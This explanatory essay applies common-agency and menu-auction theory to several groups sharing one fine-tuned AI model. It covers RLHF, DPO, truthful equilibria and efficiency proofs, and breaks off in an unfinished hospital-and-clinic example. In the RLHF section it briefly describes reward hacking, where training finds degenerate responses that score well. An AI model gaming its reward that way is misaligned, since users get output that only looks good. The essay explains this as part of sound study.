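# Training feedback and transferable payments as ways for many principals to influence one AI system

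## One agent, many principals, and two ways to influence it

In common agency, several parties try to influence one decision-maker at the same time. Economists call the parties principals and the decision-maker the agent. Legislators are the usual example. *Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, 1997) lists voters, campaign contributors and party officials among those who try to influence legislators, and each may want something different from the same vote.

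*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) distinguishes two ways that several principals come to share one agent. Sometimes the principals choose to hand a decision to the same agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through a broker who also carries other firms' goods. In other cases the agent has the right to decide from the start, and everyone affected has to try to influence the agent. For example, a state and a federal government both tax the same firm, and a brand manager answers to both the marketing director and the finance director. If the principals could agree beforehand, they would act as a single principal, and the older theory of one principal and one agent would apply. Often they can't agree. For example, the law forbids competitors in the same industry to coordinate openly, and government agencies are notoriously bad at coordinating.

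Users of a shared AI model are in much the same position. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a provider that fine-tunes one large language model (trains it further for a narrower purpose) on behalf of several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city. A cancer centre might want long answers that discuss the trial evidence, while an emergency hospital might want the dose in the first line. Separate models would cost too much, so the hospitals share one, and each has a reason to push the training toward the answers it prefers.

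### Paying for an action

Suppose a legislator must choose between three versions of a bill, and two lobbies care about the result. Each lobby says how much it will contribute for each version: nothing for the one it dislikes, a little for one it finds acceptable, and a lot for its favourite. The legislator weighs the total offered for each version against any personal distaste for it, then chooses. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, call this a menu auction. They also had everyday cases in mind, such as regular diners who tip a waiter according to the service.

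In their notation, principal $i$ ends up with

$$n_i(s) = g_i(s) - f_i(s)$$

where $s$ is the action the agent takes, $g_i(s)$ is what that action is worth to the principal in money, $f_i(s)$ is the payment the principal promised for it, and $n_i(s)$ is what remains. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i f_i(s) - d(s)$$

where the first term adds up the payments that all the principals promised for $s$, and $d(s)$ is the agent's own dislike of the action, again in money.

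The payment $f_i(s)$ is subtracted in the lobby's line and added in the legislator's, so the legislator gains exactly what the lobby gives up. Because the payment depends on $s$, the lobby can offer different sums for different versions, and it pays only for the one that passes. Dixit and colleagues keep these features in a more general model, except that a payment may lower the giver's utility (a number for how well off somebody is) by a different amount than it raises the receiver's.

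### Training a model on comparisons

People who use an AI model give feedback by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or by choosing the better of two responses shown side by side. They rarely promise the model anything. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes both interfaces and the professional workforces that developers hire to make such choices. When money changes hands, it usually goes to the raters. Lambert's example of a smaller contract for preference data lasts about six weeks and costs the developer around half a million dollars.

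Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into behaviour. It was central to ChatGPT's success and is now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. AI judges supply a growing part of the feedback. According to Lambert, RLHF still handles style and the subtler preferences that nobody can write down as a test. Hospitals are likely to disagree with one another about both.

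The process starts with a model that can already follow instructions. A rater first compares two responses to the same prompt. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response is a polite draft apology with a new date. The other advises the student to say they were busy and adds that professors have to deal with it. The rater picks the first, and the developer records it as the winner and the other as the loser. Some interfaces also have raters score how much better the winner is, on a scale of up to eight points, but according to Lambert, developers generally reduce the score to a win or loss before training.

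Next comes a formula that links comparisons to scores. It is the Bradley–Terry model, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The sign $\succ$ means "preferred to", the vertical bar means "given", and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. That probability is 50 per cent if the two scores are equal, 73 per cent if $y_1$ scores one point higher, and 88 per cent if it scores two points higher. Economists call this formula the logit model of choice and have used it to study how commuters choose between car and train. Zeng and colleagues derive it by assuming that a rater perceives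 each response's true score plus some random error.

Nobody observes the scores, so the developer estimates them with a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The developer trains it until the formula assigns as high a probability as possible to the choices the raters made. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. A lead of 3 points means that raters would choose the higher-scoring response about 95 times in 100.

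Finally the developer trains the language model itself to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

$\pi$ is the model in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from a collection $D$ and the trained model's responses to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models differ. It is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of $\pi$'s probability to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$'s, and it is zero when the models agree. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference counts.

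The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from responses like those of the starting model, and its scores become unreliable for responses that differ too much from these. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that without the penalty, training finds degenerate responses that happen to score well, which is called reward hacking.

This last problem has an exact solution: multiply each response's old probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Raising one response's reward by one point relative to another's therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7 if $\beta$ is 1, and by about 7.4 if $\beta$ is one half. Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Their method is quicker, but it has the same objective, and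 a rater's influence comes from the same source.

All of this assumes that every rater perceives the same underlying reward with some error, which is false when there are many principals. Suppose the cancer centre's raters always choose the long answer, the emergency hospital's always choose the short one, and each side supplies half of the comparisons. The formula then fits a lead of zero, as it would if every rater were indifferent. If the cancer centre supplies three quarters of the comparisons, the long answer gets a lead of 1.1 points, and with $\beta$ at 1 its odds triple. Influence here depends on the number of ratings, not on how strongly the raters feel. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, object that such pooling combines people's preferences by a rule that nobody openly chose.

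Sun and colleagues state the rule explicitly in a model where each group submits its own reward model. The provider multiplies each group's average reward by the number of people in the group, adds up the results, subtracts a penalty for departing from the starting model, and trains the AI system to maximize the result. A hospital with 300 staff therefore gets three times the weight of one with 100, if both report their size and preferences honestly.

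### Surplus, efficiency and honest reports

Comparing the two channels requires some terms from economics, starting with quasilinear utility. Utility is quasilinear if it equals the value of the action plus or minus a constant times money. Sun and colleagues assume this form for their groups, with each group's utility equal to the value it gets from the model minus what it pays. A dollar then matters equally to everyone at any level of wealth, which may be a fair approximation for a large hospital but a poor one for a patient with an overdraft.

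When utility is quasilinear, parties can use money to transfer utility to one another at a fixed rate, a condition economists call transferable utility. Dixit and colleagues object that this leaves out concerns about distribution. If a dollar is worth the same to everyone, a policymaker who simply adds up utilities has no reason to care whether a rich or a poor person holds it.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Total surplus is the sum of everyone's gains in one unit, usually money. The difference shows up in a small invented case, where the provider can train the shared model in three ways and the hospitals' gains are in thousands of dollars:

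| Training | Cancer centre | Emergency hospital | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Medium answers | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Inconsistent answers | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Inconsistent answers are inefficient, since both hospitals prefer medium ones. Without payments, long and medium answers are both Pareto efficient, because switching from either to the other makes someone worse off. Only long answers maximise total surplus.

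If the hospitals can pay each other, the cancer centre can offer 4 in return for long answers. Each hospital then ends up with 6, which is more than either got from medium answers. Any payment between 3 and 6 would make both better off. So when utility is transferable, medium answers are no longer Pareto efficient, and the only efficient choice is the one with the largest surplus. A proof that a procedure leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome is therefore a much weaker guarantee when the principals can't compensate each other, because that outcome may not have the largest surplus.

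In common agency the principals pay the agent and not each other. This restriction matters little because the agent responds to the total payment offered, so each principal can offset what the others offer. Bernheim and Whinston describe the result as implicit side payments through the agent. Efficiency in these models also covers only the principals and the agent, so it excludes a patient who gives no feedback and pays nothing.

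A procedure is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting what it wants, whatever the others report. Averaging is not strategyproof. If one hospital wants answers of 300 words, the other wants 100, and the provider trains for the mean of their requests, the first hospital can ask for 500 and get the 300 it wants.

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) apply a theorem of Allan Gibbard to an AI system that serves many people. Loosely stated, the theorem is that if a procedure has more than two possible outcomes and no one person controls the result, someone will sometimes have a reason to misreport their preferences. One known way around this is to assume quasilinear utility and allow payments. Fickinger and colleagues set this option aside because no money passes between the people and the system in their model.

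A procedure can lead to efficient outcomes without being strategyproof. In a menu auction, the best offer for a bidder, such as a lobby, depends on what its rivals offer. Bernheim and Whinston nevertheless proved that one natural class of equilibria leads to an efficient action, and Dixit and colleagues extended the result to cases where utility is not transferable.

### Can feedback stand in for money?

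The proofs depend on certain properties of a payment, not on anything specific to lobbies or legislators. The question is therefore which properties of money the efficiency theorems need, and whether feedback has them. Feedback somewhat resembles payment, since training moves a model towards whatever scores well, much as a contribution moves a legislator. But the rater gives up only a few seconds, and it is not obvious that anyone receives anything.

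One position is that feedback already works enough like a payment for the efficiency results to carry over to shared models. Conitzer and colleagues treat feedback as more like a vote, which developers should combine using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision. Sun and colleagues would have the provider charge each group real money for its influence on training. A fourth position is to give every participant a fixed budget of credits to spend on the decisions they care about most, so that using more influence on one decision leaves them less for others and no one needs to be rich to have a say.

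## Menu auctions and the case for payments

In a menu auction, the principals announce their offers simultaneously, and then the agent chooses. Payments can't be negative, so a principal can reward the agent but can't fine it. Bernheim and Whinston assume that the principals know one another's values, as rival building contractors tend to know each other's costs. They look for Nash equilibria, sets of offers where no principal can gain by changing only its own offer.

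Most of what follows uses an invented example. The agent can take action A, B or C and has no preference among them. The values are in dollars.

| Action | Value to principal 1 | Value to principal 2 | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 9 |

B is a compromise worth more in total than either principal's favourite, but the principals can easily fail to reach it. Suppose principal 1 offers 9 for A and nothing else, while principal 2 offers 9 for C and nothing else. The agent takes A, so principal 1 nets 1 and principal 2 nets nothing. Neither can do better by changing only its own offers. To get B, principal 1 would have to pay 9 for something it values at 7, and principal 2 would have to pay 9 for something it values at 6. These offers are therefore an equilibrium, even though the total value is 3 dollars less than the 13 available from B.

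Bernheim and Whinston found the same problem in an auction of an object that comes in two pieces. They list six equilibria, four of which are inefficient. In one, both bidders bid only for the whole object, and each is right to do so as long as the other does. Contractors bidding on a large building project could similarly treat it as indivisible because the others do, even though they all know that the client could split it. Assuming that players occasionally make mistakes, which is the usual technical fix, does not eliminate the bad equilibria.

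### Truthful schedules

In the bad equilibrium, neither principal makes a serious offer for B. A principal with a truthful payment schedule would make one. It settles on a net gain $n_i$ that it wants to keep, and for each action it offers whatever the action is worth to it beyond that:

$$f_i(s) = \max\{g_i(s) - n_i,\ 0\}$$

If principal 1 wants to keep 4 dollars of the value it gets, it offers 6 dollars for A, 3 for B and nothing for C. It is then equally happy with A and B, because B is worth 3 dollars less to it and also costs 3 dollars less. The difference between these two offers truthfully reflects how much more it values A, but each offer is 4 dollars less than it would be willing to pay.

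Bernheim and Whinston proved that whatever the other principals offer, at least one of a principal's best replies is truthful, so it loses nothing by limiting itself to truthful bids. Starting from any best reply, the principal can keep its payment for the action the agent chooses and replace its other payments with the truthful ones that give the same net gain. If the agent still chooses that action, the principal's gain is unchanged. If the agent switches, it must be to an action for which the principal has raised its offer. The principal now pays for that action, and because a truthful schedule gives it the same net gain from every action it pays for, its gain is again unchanged.

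In the bad equilibrium, principal 1 nets 1, so its truthful bid adds an offer of 6 for B. This offer alone costs it nothing, because the agent still chooses A, which pays 9. Principal 2 nets nothing, so its truthful bid offers 6 for B as well as 9 for C. If both principals bid truthfully, the agent can collect 12 for B and switches to it.

That is more than the principals need to pay. Principal 1 can cut its offer for B to 3, because the agent would then get 9 for B, as much as for C. Principal 1 now nets 4, and its truthful schedule is 6 for A, 3 for B and nothing for C. Principal 2 can then lower its own offers to 3 for B and 6 for C, after which neither principal can gain by changing its offers.

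| Action | Principal 1 offers | Principal 2 offers | Agent would get | Principal 1 would net | Principal 2 would net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The agent takes B, each principal pays 3, and the agent gets 6. In equilibrium, A and C must each bring the agent 6 as well. Principal 2 pays nothing for A, so if A brought the agent only 5, principal 2 could take a dollar off both of its offers and still get B. Principal 1 pays nothing for C, so C limits principal 1 in the same way. Each principal pays just enough for the agent to do as well as it would if that principal had stayed away.

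The agent is indifferent among A, B and C, but it can't settle on A or C, because the disappointed principal would then add a cent to its offer for B. Bernheim and Whinston treat such ties as a by-product of assuming that money is infinitely divisible.

Each principal's payment of 3 also equals the harm it does to the other. Without principal 1, principal 2 would get C, which it values at 9, instead of B, which it values at 6. With two principals and an agent that has no preferences of its own, each principal therefore pays its VCG payment in the truthful equilibrium.

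### Why the agent picks the largest surplus

Suppose that both schedules are truthful and the agent is about to take A. A move to B would lower principal 1's value by 3 and raise principal 2's by 6. On a truthful schedule, the payment moves with the value, except that it can't fall below zero. So if $s$ is the action the agent is about to take and $s^*$ is any other,

$$f_i(s^*) - f_i(s) \ \geq\ g_i(s^*) - g_i(s)$$

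Summing this over all the principals and subtracting the change in the agent's own dislike of the action from both sides leaves the agent's gain from switching on the left and the change in total surplus on the right. Switching from A to B raises the surplus by 3, so the agent would gain at least 3 and would never have settled on A. By the same argument, an agent that cares only about its own payoff chooses the action that maximises total surplus, for any number of principals and any set of actions.

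Bernheim and Whinston also proved that a truthful equilibrium always exists, which is harder because the agent's choice can change abruptly when one offer overtakes another. In a truthful equilibrium, the agent's action is efficient even if principals with similar tastes free-ride on each other's payments, as people do when a neighbourhood collects money for a playground.

Bernheim and Whinston's other argument for truthful equilibria is that they are stable even when principals can talk to each other. The principals net 1 and 0 in the bad equilibrium and 4 and 3 in the truthful one, so if they could talk, even without binding agreements, both would want to switch to the truthful one. Bernheim and Whinston call an equilibrium coalition-proof if no group of principals can agree on a change that benefits all its members and that no smaller group among them would then want to abandon. They proved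 that every truthful equilibrium is coalition-proof, and that any other coalition-proof equilibrium gives the principals the same payoffs as some truthful one.

### How the loser gets compensated

Principal 1 values A 3 dollars more than B. Principal 2 pays the agent 3 dollars for B, so principal 1 can get B for 3 dollars, whereas A would have cost it 6. This discount makes up for principal 1's preference for A, even though principal 2 never pays it anything. Because utility is quasilinear, the discount is as good as cash, and the whole group behaves as if its members could pay one another directly.

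In the example, the agent takes 6 of the 13 dollars of surplus. Bernheim and Whinston showed that the agent gets more when the principals' preferences conflict more. If principal 1 instead valued A at 12, the agent would still choose B and principal 1 would still net 4, but principal 2 would drop to 1 and the agent would collect 8. Principal 1's stronger preference for A would only move money from principal 2 to the agent. If both principals had the same favourite, the agent would get nothing.

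### When money matters more to some than to others

So far a dollar has been worth the same to everyone. Dixit and colleagues give a version in which it can differ between people, as long as it stays constant for each of them. Principal $i$ has utility $\omega_i(a) - \kappa_i c_i$, where $a$ is the action, $\omega_i(a)$ is how much the principal likes it, $c_i$ is the payment and $\kappa_i$ is the utility the principal loses with each dollar. The agent has utility $\Gamma(a) + \gamma \sum_i c_i$, where $\Gamma(a)$ is its own liking for the action and $\gamma$ is the utility it gains from each dollar. In a truthful equilibrium the agent then chooses the action that maximises

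$$\frac{\Gamma(a)}{\gamma} + \sum_i \frac{\omega_i(a)}{\kappa_i}$$

Dividing by $\kappa_i$ converts a principal's preference into dollars, so each term in the sum is the amount the principal would be willing to pay. A principal with a small $\kappa_i$ cares little about spending money, so its preference gets a large weight. Dividing by $\gamma$ does the same for the agent. If $\gamma$ is small, the agent cares little about money, and its own preferences dominate the sum.

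Dixit and colleagues state this for cases where every principal pays something for the chosen action and none has reached its payment limit. Bernheim and Whinston had earlier derived the same kind of weighting for principals whose money is worth more per dollar to the agent, and their version also allows some principals to pay nothing.

The weights can change the outcome. In the example, suppose losing a dollar reduces principal 2's utility by only a third as much as it reduces principal 1's. In dollars, B is now worth 18 to principal 2 and C is worth 27. The totals are 10 for A, 25 for B and 27 for C, so the agent takes C. Neither principal likes any action more or less than before, but principal 2 minds spending money less, perhaps because it is rich. The outcome is still Pareto efficient, but this is a problem for anyone who hoped payments would measure how strongly people feel.

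The formula is best known for its use in the theory of tariffs. *Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman 1992; final version 1994) treats the government as the agent. The principals are lobbies for the owners of assets that are useful in only one industry, such as steel mills. The lobbies offer campaign contributions that depend on the tariffs the government sets, and the government cares about both total contributions and voters' welfare.

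Let $\lambda$ be the weight the government gives to a dollar of voters' welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. Then $\Gamma$ is $\lambda$ times the welfare of all voters, while $\gamma$ and every $\kappa_i$ equal one. The government therefore maximises $\lambda$ times the welfare of all voters plus the welfare of the lobbies' members. Because members are counted in both terms, a dollar for a member counts $\lambda + 1$, while a dollar for any other voter counts $\lambda$. Members count double if $\lambda$ is 1, but only about a tenth more if it is 9. If every voter belonged to a lobby, all would count equally, and the government would do what is best for voters as a whole.

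Goldberg and Maggi, in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, checked these predictions against American trade protection in 1983 and found that the pattern across industries was consistent with them. This is decent support for the weighted sum but weaker support for the bidding behind it, since the study did not observe what lobbies had promised for each possible tariff.

### Do bidders find the truthful equilibrium?

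The efficiency result covers only truthful equilibria, and the principals might end up in another kind. In *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying*, Kirchsteiger and Prat (2001) call an equilibrium natural if each principal makes a positive offer for at most one alternative. The bad equilibrium above, with 9 for A and 9 for C, is natural. They ran a laboratory experiment using a game in which the natural and truthful equilibria lead to different alternatives. Players reached the natural equilibrium in 65 per cent of matches and the truthful one in less than 5 per cent.

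This is only one game, and players with more practice or more chance to talk might do better. Still, the truthful equilibrium predicted play poorly here, even though economists routinely use it to predict what lobbies will do. The appeal of the natural equilibrium is easy to see, because a bidder only has to decide how much to offer for its favourite outcome, whereas a truthful bidder also has to decide what to offer for every compromise.

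It might help to have the principals announce their offers publicly and one after another. In *Sequential Common Agency*, Prat and Rustichini (1998) proved that under this rule the agent takes an efficient action in every equilibrium in which all players respond sensibly at each step. The result doesn't require assuming that the bids are truthful. It holds because whoever moves first pays less for an action the more the next principal likes it, and so takes the other's preferences into account without meaning to.

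In the example, principal 1 could open with an offer of 3 for B and nothing else. Principal 2 can then accept B for free and keep 6, or win C by offering 3 and also keep 6, so it has no reason to bid against B. The agent gets 3, half of what it got when the offers were simultaneous. Prat and Rustichini point out that an agent with power over the rules is therefore unlikely to pick this procedure. But they think much real lobbying resembles it, since interest groups in Washington testify in turn at public hearings.

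### Promises that nobody can enforce

Bernheim and Whinston assume that the principals pay what they offered, although the agent acts in the second stage and is paid only afterwards. A lobby that cared only about this one bill would keep the money, and a legislator who expected that would ignore all the offers. According to Dixit and colleagues, lobbies typically make implicit offers of campaign support, which keeps the offers legal. Presumably it also means that a legislator can't enforce them in court.

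Reputation can fill some of the gap. Prat and Rustichini argue that a lobby known for generosity makes a kind of promise whenever it states its views at a hearing, and that breaking a public promise would damage its reputation. It could break a secret promise without that damage. So the assumption is most plausible for principals who deal with the same agent repeatedly and publicly.

Payments also have to depend on something the principals can observe. Lefebvre and Martimort (2023) study a policy-maker who can work harder to get a reform through. The lobbies see whether the reform passes but not the effort. If payments could run in both directions, the lobbies' payment schedules would still reflect their preferences and the result would be efficient. But the policy-maker would have to pay a lobby that the reform had hurt. When Lefebvre and Martimort rule out such negative payments, the schedules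 no longer match preferences, and the only equilibrium is inefficient.

### When the agent knows more than the principals

The assumption of complete information matters most, and Martimort and Stole have examined it in the most detail, first in *Menu Auctions and Influence Games with Private Information* (2015) and then more generally in *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information* (2024). In their models, the agent knows something about itself that the principals don't. For example, the agent might supply a public good and know what each unit costs to produce, while the principals know only how likely each possible cost is.

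Consider a principal who values each unit at $v_i$. It would like to pay more so that an expensive supplier will produce another unit. The trouble is that a cheap supplier can take advantage of the same offer and pocket the difference, which economists call an information rent. To save on this rent, the principal offers less than $v_i$ for the extra unit. In the equilibrium that Martimort and Stole concentrate on, its offer for the last unit that a supplier with cost $\theta$ produces is

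$$\max\left\{v_i - \frac{F(\theta)}{f(\theta)},\ 0\right\}$$

Here $F(\theta)$ is the probability that the supplier's cost is $\theta$ or less, and $f(\theta)$ is the probability density at $\theta$. The fraction is large when the principal must overpay many cheaper suppliers for each supplier it is trying to reach.

A single principal also makes this trade-off, but when there are several, each makes it separately and the reductions add up. Suppose costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the fraction equal to $\theta$, and two principals each value a unit at 0.5. Each offers a supplier with cost 0.2 a payment of 0.3 for the last unit, or 0.6 together. A merged principal would subtract the 0.2 only once and offer 0.8. Suppliers with costs above 0.5 get no offer from the separate principals, but a merged one would still pay them something. Martimort and Stole compare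 this to a tragedy of the commons. Each principal reduces the agent's rent for its own benefit and ignores the other principals' losses from the lower output.

Payments have less influence when the same total value is divided among more principals. If ten principals share a total value of 1 equally, they have no influence on any supplier with a cost above 0.1. As the number of principals grows without limit, the agent's behavior approaches what it would be without payments. Unequal stakes help somewhat, because one principal with a large interest keeps paying where many small ones have dropped out. With complete information, the division would make no difference. The loss of influence is a concern for applying menu auctions to a shared AI model, because if the provider knows its own costs and the users don't, a very large number of users with small stakes might have almost no influence through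 payments.

Principals who want opposite things cause a different distortion. Martimort and Stole describe a legislator who divides a budget between two groups and who alone knows how strongly they favour one of them. A mildly biased legislator who might give their preferred group 60 per cent if both groups knew the bias gives it 80 per cent when the bias is private. Two thirds of all legislators with private biases give one group everything. Each group makes its best offers to legislators who already favour it, and limits the payments that would win over the others because friendly legislators would take those payments too.

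There are again infinitely many equilibria. In some, the lobbies on both sides pay nothing for moderate policies, and legislators who would have chosen a moderate policy move to the nearest policy that a lobby pays for.

An outcome that is inefficient for the players can benefit everyone else. Martimort and Stole rework Grossman and Helpman's tariff model so that only the government knows how much it cares about welfare. Two groups of producers that lobby separately then get a lower tariff than they would as a single lobby, so the country stays closer to free trade. In Grossman and Helpman's version, which assumes complete information, merging the groups doesn't change the tariff.

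The 1986 result can still hold, at least approximately, when the agent has private information. As that information shrinks, the payments in Martimort and Stole's main equilibrium approach the truthful ones. An efficient equilibrium also returns if the parties sign their contracts before the agent learns its costs and the agent can't back out afterwards. Hospitals could meet the timing condition by committing to payments before the provider knows what the training will cost, but people who start using a model after its release could not.

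## Efficient outcomes when utility cannot be transferred

Under quasilinear utility, a dollar can matter more to one principal than to another, but each principal values every dollar equally, however many it has. Few people or organisations value money this way, since losing 1,000 dollars hurts them more when they have 2,000 than when they have 200,000.

Dixit and colleagues wanted a theory of taxes and transfers, where this flaw is serious. If a government gives extra weight to the groups that lobby it, and every dollar matters equally to its owner, the government has no reason to stop taking from the unorganised groups until they have just enough to subsist on, because losing the last dollar hurts them no more than losing the first. The theory also can't predict how the government will split the proceeds among its favourites. Dixit and colleagues considered both features unrealistic, so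 they rebuilt the menu auction to work for almost any attitude to money and proved that truthful bidding still leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome.

### What non-transferable utility means

Dixit and colleagues describe utility in their model as non-transferable. The principals still pay the agent, but people now value an extra dollar less as they get richer, so a payment no longer transfers utility at a fixed rate.

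In matching theory, which studies who pairs up with whom, "non-transferable" has a stricter meaning. *The nonlinear Bernstein-Schrödinger equation in Economics* (2015) uses it only for problems in which partners cannot compensate each other at all. It uses "imperfectly transferable" for intermediate cases, such as spouses who trade favours that may burden the giver more than they benefit the receiver. By that usage, the model of Dixit and colleagues has imperfectly transferable utility.

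The payment doesn't have to be money. Ko (2012), in *Theory of Menu Auction and Applications*, points out that lobbies often reward politicians with support at elections. Most elections are winner-take-all, so a thousand extra votes matter a great deal in a close race and almost not at all in a landslide. A model that assumes linear payments can't easily represent this.

Without a fixed rate of exchange, total surplus has no clear meaning, because how many dollars an action is worth to someone depends on how many dollars they already have. Dixit and colleagues use Pareto efficiency, which doesn't need a common unit.

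### The 1997 model

Principal $i$ has utility $U_i(a, c_i)$, where $a$ is the agent's action and $c_i$ is what the principal pays. The agent has utility $G(a, c)$, where $c$ lists the payments of all the principals. $U_i$ falls as $c_i$ rises, and $G$ rises with every payment. The principals and the agent can have any preferences over the actions.

The principals announce schedules $C_i(a)$ as in any menu auction, but payments may now have an upper limit $\bar{C}_i(a)$ as well as a lower limit of zero. The upper limit could come from a campaign finance law or from the principal's income. If a principal can offer a schedule, it can also offer any smaller one.

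Boultzis (2020), in *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models*, reduces this to three assumptions: paying makes a principal worse off, principals don't care what the others pay, and every payment makes the agent better off.

Proposition 1 describes what each principal does in equilibrium. Taking the other principals' schedules as given, it picks the action and the payment that solve

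$$\max_{a,\,c}\ U_i(a, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(a, C_{-i}(a), c)\ \geq\ \max_{a'} G(a', C_{-i}(a'), 0)$$

Here $C_{-i}$ is the set of schedules of every principal except $i$. The right-hand side of the constraint is the best the agent could do if $i$ paid nothing. Principal $i$ has to leave the agent at least that well off, or the agent would ignore $i$'s offer, but $i$ has no reason to offer more than that. As in the earlier three-action example, the agent therefore does exactly as well in equilibrium as it would if any one principal withdrew its offers.

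A truthful schedule again starts from a level of utility, $u$, that the principal wants to keep. Define $\varphi_i(a, u)$ as the payment that would bring the principal down to exactly $u$ if the agent took action $a$:

$$U_i(a, \varphi_i(a, u)) = u$$

Economists call this amount the compensating variation. The truthful schedule offers it wherever the limits permit:

$$C_i^T(a, u) = \min\{\bar{C}_i(a),\ \max[0,\ \varphi_i(a, u)]\}$$

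With quasilinear utility, $\varphi_i$ is the value of the action minus the net gain the principal wants to keep. Bernheim and Whinston used this schedule.

In the general version, the difference between a principal's offers for two actions can depend on how well off the principal ends up. Take a principal with 100 dollars whose utility is $v(a) + \ln(100 - c)$, where $c$ is its payment, $\ln$ is the natural logarithm and $v$ is 0.5 for action A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. If it wants to keep a utility of 4.7, it offers about 33 dollars for A, 10 for B and nothing for C. If it settles for 4.6, it offers about 40 for A and 19 for B. The difference between its offers for A and B shrinks from about 23 dollars to 21 because each additional dollar it gives up reduces its utility by more. With quasilinear utility, the difference would have stayed the same. The agent's choice therefore depends on how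 well off each principal ends up, which in turn depends on the agent's choice, so an economist using the model has to solve for both at once.

By Proposition 2, a principal's best replies always include a truthful schedule, for the same reason as with quasilinear utility. Proposition 3 makes truthful equilibria fairly easy to find. In general, finding an equilibrium means searching for entire schedules that are best replies to one another, and there are usually a great many. With truthful schedules, each principal adds only one unknown, the utility it keeps, and one equation, which requires that the agent would do equally well without that principal. In applications, these equations often have just one solution.

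Dixit and colleagues add that the principals have little reason to avoid truthful schedules. Everyone already knows everyone's preferences, so the principals have nothing to hide, and a truthful schedule still lets a principal keep as much for itself as it can. But players in the laboratory game mostly bid only on their favourite alternative, which is as much of a problem for this argument as in the quasilinear case.

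### Why the outcome is efficient

Proposition 4 is the main theorem: every truthful equilibrium is Pareto efficient for the principals and the agent. The proof is short.

Suppose the equilibrium leads to action $\hat{a}$ and leaves each principal $i$ with utility $\hat{u}_i$. Suppose also that the theorem is false, so some action $a'$ with payments $c'_i$ would hurt nobody and benefit somebody.

Each principal is at least as well off with $a'$ and $c'_i$ as it is in equilibrium. Its truthful schedule already offers, for $a'$, the payment that would bring it down to $\hat{u}_i$, or else the most it is able to pay. So $c'_i$ can't be larger than the amount in the schedule:

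$$c'_i \leq C_i^T(a', \hat{u}_i)$$

The agent likes payments, so it would be at least as happy with $a'$ and the scheduled payments as with $a'$ and the payments $c'$. But the agent could have had $a'$ with the scheduled payments, and it took $\hat{a}$ instead. Therefore

$$G(a', c')\ \leq\ G(a', C^T(a'))\ \leq\ G(\hat{a}, C^T(\hat{a}))$$

and the agent can't be the one who benefits.

Suppose principal $i$ would strictly prefer $a'$ at a price of $c'_i$. It could have offered $c'_i$ for $a'$. Each other principal $j$ already offers at least $c'_j$ for $a'$, so the agent would have been no worse off than in equilibrium and would have had no reason to refuse. Principal $i$ therefore missed a profitable offer, which can't happen in an equilibrium, so no such $a'$ exists.

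This general proof never adds one person's utility to another's, so it needs no common unit. It establishes only that the players have missed no improvement that all of them would accept. The quasilinear proof did add utilities, by summing the payments, and concluded that the agent picks the action with the largest surplus.

Boultzis tested how far the three assumptions can be relaxed. The result still holds if both signs are reversed together, as in a market where the principals are sellers, their bids are prices, and the agent is a buyer who would rather pay less. It doesn't hold if the agent dislikes what the principals want to give, because a principal's truthful schedule then gives the agent the most of something it dislikes for the actions that principal likes best.

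The assumption that principals ignore each other's payments can also fail. In an example from Boultzis, the agent picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and each of two principals can bid up to $a$. Each principal gets $a$, minus its own bid, plus twice the other's bid. If both bid 1 for the highest action, each principal and the agent end up with 2. But each principal would rather leave the bidding to the other, so they can end up bidding nothing. Each principal then has 1 and the agent has 0, which is worse for all three. If each principal instead gets only half of the other's bid, bidding nothing is efficient again. The theorem can fail when side effects of this kind are large, though small ones are harmless.

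### A rich and a poor principal

Suppose a hospital and a clinic share an AI model, and the provider has to train it to give either long answers or short ones. The hospital wants long answers and the clinic wants short ones. The provider cares only about money. Each of the two principals has utility

$$v + \ln(m - c)$$

where $v$ is 0.5 if it gets its way and 0 if it doesn't, $m$ is the money it starts with in thousands of dollars, and $c$ is its payment. The two care equally about winning, and they have the same attitude to money.

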